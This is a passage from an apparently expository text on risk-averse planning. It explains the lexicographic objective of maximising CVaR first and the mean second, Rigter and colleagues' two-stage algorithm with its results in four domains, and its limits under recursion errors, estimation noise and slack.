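The decision came at the start of the dry season. Reservoirs across the national system were about 72% full at the end of May, but the lower forecast for June inflows was 67% of the long-term average, the fourth-lowest figure in 96 years. The new parameters take effect with the operating programme for January 2027. The CMSE also asked for a timetable for improving the models, including work to reconcile how operators and long-term planners represent risk aversion.

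## The lexicographic objective: CVaR first, then the mean

The mixture in Brazil's planning models accepts somewhat worse dry years in return for a lower average cost. A designer who rejects every exchange of this kind can rank policies by CVaR and use the mean only to break ties:

maximise E[R] among the policies with the highest attainable CVaR_α(R).

Mathematicians call this ranking lexicographic because a dictionary orders words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. The objective is equivalent to maximizing the mean subject to a CVaR floor set at the highest attainable value. If A and B are the only options, both attain the highest CVaR, −100, so the designer chooses B for its higher mean.

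Rigter and colleagues proposed this objective for sequential decisions. They argue that the first aim in a risky application should be to avoid a poor outcome, and that profit should count only after that. They object to the mixture because it may sacrifice CVaR for the mean at any weight, and to a floor on CVaR because one that is both attainable and cautious enough can be hard to choose.

An operator who maximises CVaR alone will not accept a worse tail in return for better outcomes outside the tail, and is also indifferent to improvements outside the tail that leave the tail unchanged. But someone who believes that no profit can excuse a catastrophe can still prefer more profit when the catastrophe is equally likely and equally bad either way. The lexicographic objective allows for this preference by maximising CVaR first, then using the mean to choose among the options with the highest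 CVaR.

### Ties within an episode

The tie between A and B depends on a coincidence. If B's loss were 100.01 instead of 100, A would have the better CVaR, so the lexicographic objective would select A. A more common kind of tie, which doesn't depend on exact numbers, occurs in processes with many steps.

Suppose an agent follows a CVaR-optimal policy with threshold η, and partway through an episode its running total is so far above η that no continuation under consideration could bring the final return below it. The episode will then end outside the tail, so all of these continuations give the same CVaR, although their means may be very different.

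The operator in the previous section was in this position after earning 30 in the first step. With η = 0, taking a job that could lose 20 left the CVaR at 0 and raised the mean. The job could have lost any amount up to 30 without affecting the CVaR, so small changes to the rewards would not have removed the tie. Only a small fraction of episodes end in the tail, so in most of the others an agent may be able to choose between actions that give the same CVaR.

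### The most cautious continuation

Rigter and colleagues illustrate this with a small example in which outcomes are costs, so the tail consists of the highest costs. The initial state s₀ leads to state s₁ with probability 90% and to s₂ with probability 10%. An episode that passes through s₂ costs 10. In s₁ the agent chooses between actions c, d and e. Action c can lead to a cost of 20, while d and e never cost more than 10. Action e has the lowest worst case, and d has a lower mean than e. At α = 10%, the best attainable CVaR and the threshold are both 10.

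The table fills in the example with illustrative costs that fit this description.

| Action in s₁ | Cost after reaching s₁ | Mean cost of an episode | CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 20 with probability 10%, else 0 | 2.8 | 19 |
| d | 10 with probability 20%, else 2 | 4.24 | 10 |
| e | 6 for certain | 6.4 | 10 |

Action c has the best mean, but it gives 9% of all episodes a cost of 20, so worse outcomes fill most of the tail. Actions d and e tie on CVaR, and d's mean cost is 2.16 lower.

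A planner that uses the recursion over risk levels from Chow and colleagues still chooses e. The adversary in that recursion has a budget of 10 here, so it puts all the probability on s₂ and none on s₁, which makes the risk level in s₁ zero. CVaR at level zero is the worst possible outcome, so the planner minimises the worst-case cost in s₁. This is the most cautious way to break the tie, and the extra caution does not improve the CVaR.

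With the mixture, by contrast, the weight on CVaR falls to 0 at s₁ for every w below 1, as it did after the operator's good start, so the planner considers only the mean from then on. At w = 1 the formula for the new weight gives 0/0, which reflects that CVaR alone does not determine what to do in such a state.

### Two propositions and an algorithm

Rigter and colleagues' method follows the CVaR policy until the episode has left the tail, then switches to a policy that maximises the mean. The following two propositions, stated in terms of returns, justify the switch.

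By the first proposition, if an episode reaches a point to which the adversary gives zero probability, some continuation from there guarantees a final return of at least η. This holds because the adversary applies the full factor 1/α to every outcome strictly below η, so no such outcome can follow that point under the current policy. Continuing with that policy therefore provides the guarantee.

According to the second proposition, the agent can switch to any continuation that guarantees a return of at least η without changing the CVaR. This follows from the threshold formula. With η fixed at the old policy's quantile, episodes in which the agent switches have no shortfall below η, and the other episodes are unchanged. The expected shortfall below η therefore can't rise, so the CVaR can't fall. If the CVaR was already the best attainable, it can't rise either.

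These results lead to an algorithm with four steps of preparation:

1. Solve the recursion over states and risk levels to get a CVaR policy.
2. Simulate many episodes with this policy and use the α-quantile of their returns as η. An exact calculation would require a search through a very large number of possible histories.
3. For each state and action, calculate the best remaining return that the agent can guarantee, by working backwards as if chance always led to the worst possible next state.
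4. Plan a second policy that maximises the mean, with the running total as part of the state. An action is available only if the running total plus the guaranteed remaining return is at least η.

The agent follows the CVaR policy and keeps track of the adversary's factors. When chance leads to a state with a factor of zero, the agent switches to the second policy for the rest of the episode.

After any action available in the fourth step, the agent can still keep the return at or above η by following the continuation with the best guarantee. In the example, η is −10 in terms of returns. Action c is unavailable because it could bring the return to −20. Actions d and e are available, and the agent chooses d because it has the better mean.

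The available actions depend on luck so far. If η is −10 and the running total is −3, the agent can consider any action that limits further losses to 7. At a running total of +20, it can consider any action that limits them to 30. Rigter and colleagues used 100 values of the running total in this step and 30 risk levels in the first, and interpolated between them.

### Results in four domains

Rigter and colleagues compared their method with the standard CVaR planner and a planner that optimizes only the mean, at α = 2% and α = 20%, using 20,000 evaluation episodes for each policy. They used four domains, three of which are the inventory problem, the betting game and the route planning in Los Angeles described earlier. In the fourth, a submarine has 15 steps to reach one of several treasures, and the more valuable ones are further away. It moves in the intended direction with probability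 60% and veers to each side with probability 20%. Each step costs 5, and the episode ends with a cost of 500 minus the value of the treasure.

All the results are costs. The last column gives the mean cost of the policy that considers only the mean.

| Domain | α | CVaR, standard planner | CVaR, lexicographic | Mean, standard planner | Mean, lexicographic | Best mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
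| Inventory control | 2% | 386.5 | 386.9 | 286.2 | 250.4 | 235.6 |
| Inventory control | 20% | 360.7 | 360.3 | 272.5 | 250.1 | 235.6 |
| Betting game | 2% | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 58.3 |
| Betting game | 20% | 92.0 | 91.9 | 83.0 | 75.6 | 58.3 |
| Submarine | 2% | 502.3 | 503.0 | 402.7 | 352.1 | 315.2 |
| Submarine | 20% | 422.3 | 422.8 | 349.5 | 340.1 | 315.2 |
| Route planning | 2% | 210.2 | 211.2 | 167.4 | 164.1 | 120.2 |
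| Route planning | 20% | 172.1 | 171.6 | 134.1 | 132.8 | 120.2 |

The CVaRs of the two risk-averse planners never differ by more than about 1.3 standard errors, as the second proposition predicts, but the improvement in the mean varies widely. In inventory control at α = 2%, the lexicographic method closes 71% of the gap between the standard planner's mean and the best mean. For the submarine, it closes 58% at α = 2% and 27% at α = 20%. In route planning, it closes less than 10% at either level.

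In the betting game at α = 20%, the lexicographic objective raises the player's average final sum from about 17 to 24. Winning the jackpot usually puts the player far enough ahead to be certain of finishing above the threshold. The standard planner then stops betting because it minimises the worst case, while the lexicographic planner bets aggressively with the surplus. At α = 2% the lexicographic objective changes nothing, because never betting has a strictly better CVaR than any policy that bets, so there is no tie for the mean to break.

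In the submarine results, the policy that considers only the mean does badly in the tail. Its CVaR at α = 2% is 575, the cost of using all 15 steps and finding nothing.

Computing the second policy added 5% to 31% to the planning time in three domains and about 150% in inventory control. The first stage was already slow. In the betting game, the standard CVaR planner took about 100 minutes, while the planner for the mean took 35 seconds.

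In his doctoral thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) adds that the method did not improve results for some start and destination pairs in Los Angeles. It helps only if the agent can reach a point from which it has several ways to guarantee the threshold. A driver who could still hit a severe traffic jam on every route never reaches such a point.

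### Ties the algorithm leaves unbroken

Rigter and colleagues present their algorithm as a solution to the lexicographic problem, but it breaks ties only after the episode has left the tail. Suppose an operator must set a machine to A or B before chance determines whether it breaks down. Both settings have a CVaR of −100, so the first stage may select either. If it selects A when B has the higher mean, the second stage can't correct the choice, because the operator has no decisions left. Given an exact first stage and threshold, the method does ensure a mean at least as high as that of the CVaR policy it starts from.

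Robust optimisation, which chooses the decision with the best worst case, has the same difficulty. *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, by Iancu and Trichakis, proposes a remedy for problems with a single decision. A worst-case-optimal solution is Pareto robustly optimal if no other solution does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. In tests on portfolios, inventory and project management, these solutions could perform significantly better than ordinary robust ones, with little extra computation.

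When the decision has two stages, this criterion can fail to rule out waste in the first one. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from radiation therapy. Two parts of a tumour each need a dose between 50 and 60, and doctors learn the exact requirements halfway through treatment. Each of the two treatment stages delivers between 20 and 40 to the whole tumour, and healthy tissue receives a fixed fraction of the total. In the worst case the requirement is 60, and any first dose from 20 to 40 allows a total of exactly 60, so all of them tie.

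If both parts of the tumour turn out to need only 50, doctors who gave 25 at first can give another 25, but doctors who gave 35 must still give at least 20, for a total of 55. A first dose above 30 is never better than a dose of 25 and sometimes worse, yet it satisfies the single-stage criterion among plans with a fixed second dose. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore require that no other combination of a first decision and a rule for the second dominate the chosen combination. They prove that such solutions exist for a broad class of linear two-stage problems. They focus on the first decision because a planner can usually recalculate the second once the facts are known, but cannot take back the first.

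The lexicographic objective itself, as opposed to the algorithm, never selects a dominated policy when every scenario has positive probability. A policy that is never worse and sometimes better has at least the same CVaR and a higher mean, so it ranks higher. Robust optimisation often works without probabilities, in which case it has no mean to break ties with and needs a separate criterion.

### What the fault in the recursion changes

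The first stage also relies on the recursion over risk levels, which can select a policy with a suboptimal CVaR. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this can happen however finely the program divides the risk levels, so the method of Rigter and colleagues doesn't guarantee an optimal CVaR. The experiments don't show whether the CVaRs were optimal in the four domains, because both risk-averse planners used the same first stage. The matching CVaRs are evidence that the switch is harmless, but a better CVaR may have been available.

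The second stage is still useful. The proof from the threshold formula doesn't assume that the initial policy is optimal, so switching to a continuation that guarantees η never lowers any policy's CVaR.

Detecting the right moment to switch is less reliable, because the first proposition assumes that the recursion's adversary is the true worst case for the policy. Godbout and Durand analyse a counterexample in which the true worst case doubles the probability of one branch and reduces the other's to zero, while the recursion's adversary leaves both unchanged. A program that waited for a factor of zero would never switch in this process. The program can avoid this by checking at each step whether some continuation guarantees a final return of at least η, and switching as soon as one does.

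The first stage needs a different method. Hau and colleagues note that their counterexamples do not affect methods that add the running total to the state, such as the threshold method in the previous section. With a small change, that method also breaks ties that arise before the episode leaves the tail. For each candidate threshold η, the program works backwards and finds, at every state and running total, the actions that maximise the mean of min(R, η), then chooses the one among them with the best ordinary mean. Finally, it compares the thresholds by the CVaR they attain, breaking ties by the mean.

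In the three-action example, η = −10 leads to action d and η = −6 leads to action e. Both thresholds attain the best CVaR, −10, but d has a mean return of −4.24 and e has −6.4, so the program selects d. It also selects B over A at every threshold. At thresholds up to 0, their capped means are equal, so the program selects B for its higher ordinary mean. Above 0, B's capped mean is higher too.

When there are too many thresholds to try them all, the program can search a grid of them. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that a grid search combined with distributional dynamic programming comes within a known error of the best CVaR. But the program can't identify exact ties if it has only an approximate value for the best CVaR.

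### When the ties are only estimates

Estimation error is a general problem for the lexicographic objective because the mean matters only when two CVaRs are exactly equal. In the earlier comparison of 400 sampled episodes each of A and B, A had the higher CVaR estimate in about 32% of cases, and a program that applied the lexicographic rule to these estimates would choose A in those cases.

Larger samples don't solve this problem, because the true CVaRs are equal. As the samples grow, the probability that the program chooses A approaches about 34%.

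The program can instead treat CVaRs as tied when they differ by less than a chosen slack. With 400 episodes, a slack of 45 would make it choose B about 99% of the time, but 45 is a large tolerance when the CVaR is −100. With 40,000 episodes, a slack of about 5 would be enough. The slack can shrink as the sample grows, provided it stays well above the noise.

The algorithm of Rigter and colleagues also estimates its threshold, η. If the estimate is too high, the second policy has fewer actions to choose from, which lowers the mean but not the CVaR. This can easily happen in the three-action example. Under the policy that chooses e, exactly 10% of episodes return −10 and the rest return −6. In about half of simulations, fewer than 10% of the sampled episodes return −10, so the estimated quantile is −6. The program then excludes action d, and the lexicographic method gains nothing.

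If the estimate is too low, say η − δ, the second policy can lower CVaR, but by at most δ. Every episode in which the agent switches returns at least η − δ, so it has no shortfall below that level. In the other episodes, the shortfall below η − δ is no larger than the shortfall below η was. The bound then follows from the threshold formula.

These limits are more serious for learning than for planning. In his thesis, Rigter points out that the method guarantees an optimal CVaR only when it is solved exactly over the whole state space. He adds that it is unclear how to combine the method with reinforcement learning or sample-based search. For methods that can handle larger problems, Rigter suggests a weighted combination of CVaR and the mean, or another risk measure that accounts for the mean.

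### The price of refusing every trade

Even with exact calculations, the lexicographic objective chooses C and leaves the machine off, because C's CVaR is strictly higher than D's. The choice also changes abruptly. If D's loss were 0.0001 instead of 1, the operator would still leave the machine off, but if it were exactly 0, the two policies would tie on CVaR and the operator would run the machine, for an average gain of 47.5. Few people's preferences change so much over a difference of 0.0001. The objective is most convincing when a loss in the tail means something like a death or a bankruptcy, and least convincing when the tail contains only minor losses, as in D.

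Slack provides a way out here too. The objective becomes

maximise E[R] subject to CVaR_α(R) ≥ (best attainable CVaR) − ε.

With ε = 1, both C and D qualify, and the operator runs the machine. With ε = 0.9, only C qualifies. In the algorithm that checks directly for a guarantee, a designer can introduce slack by lowering η, which is 0 for C. Lowering it to −1 makes running the machine available, since D never returns less than −1, and reduces the CVaR by at most 1.

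*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a general definition for any number of ranked objectives. The definition starts with all policies and keeps those whose score on the first objective is within ε₁ of the best. Of these, it keeps the ones whose score on the second objective is within ε₂ of the best remaining score, and so on. The paper also defines a local version for policies with adjustable parameters, in which each policy has to match only the best of its neighbours.

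When CVaR is the first objective, the local version could move training off a tail barrier. Small changes to the policy there leave the CVaR unchanged, so its gradient is zero, the neighbouring policies tie, and the mean determines the next step. Following the mean would not necessarily lead to the policy with the best CVaR. In the Guarded Maze, for example, the mean favours the short path past the guard.

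An objective with slack is a CVaR floor that the designer sets relative to the best attainable CVaR. Unlike an absolute floor, it can always be met. But it shares the other main weakness of an absolute floor, because the agent will use all of the slack for even a slight gain in the mean.

A relative floor also moves when the options change. Suppose ε = 1 and the operator gets a third option, which always returns 0.5. The best attainable CVaR rises to 0.5, so the floor rises to −0.5 and excludes D. The operator now chooses the new option and gives up an average of 46.95 per episode. With an absolute floor of −1, the operator would still choose D.

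### A weight just below 1

The mixture can reproduce the lexicographic choice exactly if there are finitely many policies. Let M be the largest difference in mean between any two policies, and let δ be the smallest amount by which the CVaR of any non-optimal policy falls short of the best. Compare the lexicographic choice with a policy whose CVaR is not the best. The other policy can gain at most (1 − w)M from its mean, and it loses at least wδ from its CVaR. The lexicographic choice therefore has the higher mixture score whenever

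w > M / (M + δ).

When policies tie for the best CVaR, the mixture ranks them by their means at every w below 1. Any w between M/(M + δ) and 1 therefore leads to the same choice as the lexicographic objective.

For A, B, C and D, the largest difference in means is 52.45, between D and A. The smallest shortfall in CVaR is 1, between D and C. The formula gives a weight of about 0.981, slightly more than the 0.979 at which C overtakes D. The formula's weight guarantees the lexicographic choice, but a lower weight may be enough.

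The mixture is simpler to use than the two-stage algorithm because it needs one objective rather than two, and it breaks ties both before and after the episode leaves the tail. But a process with many steps has an enormous number of policies, and some of them may come extremely close to the best CVaR. If M = 40 and δ = 0.01, the formula requires a weight above 0.99975, where a difference of 40 in the mean counts only as much as a difference of 0.01 in the CVaR. A program that estimates CVaR from samples would be unlikely to detect a difference that small.

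When the options form a continuum, there may be no weight below 1 that gives exactly the lexicographic choice. The newsvendor with uniform demand between 0 and 100, a margin of 3 and a loss of 1 per unsold unit is an example. At α = 5%, one order, 3.75 units, has a strictly better CVaR than any other, so it is also the lexicographic choice. For weights above about 0.74, the order that maximises the mixture is

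75 / (1 + 19w),

which is more than 3.75 at every w below 1 and approaches it as w approaches 1.

At w = 0.99 the seller orders about 3.79 units. Average profit is about 0.10 higher than under the lexicographic order, and the CVaR of profit is about 0.0005 lower. Near the order that maximizes CVaR, a small change in the order has almost no effect on CVaR, so the mixture raises the mean by about 200 times as much as it lowers CVaR. A seller who uses the lexicographic objective without slack must reject even this trade.
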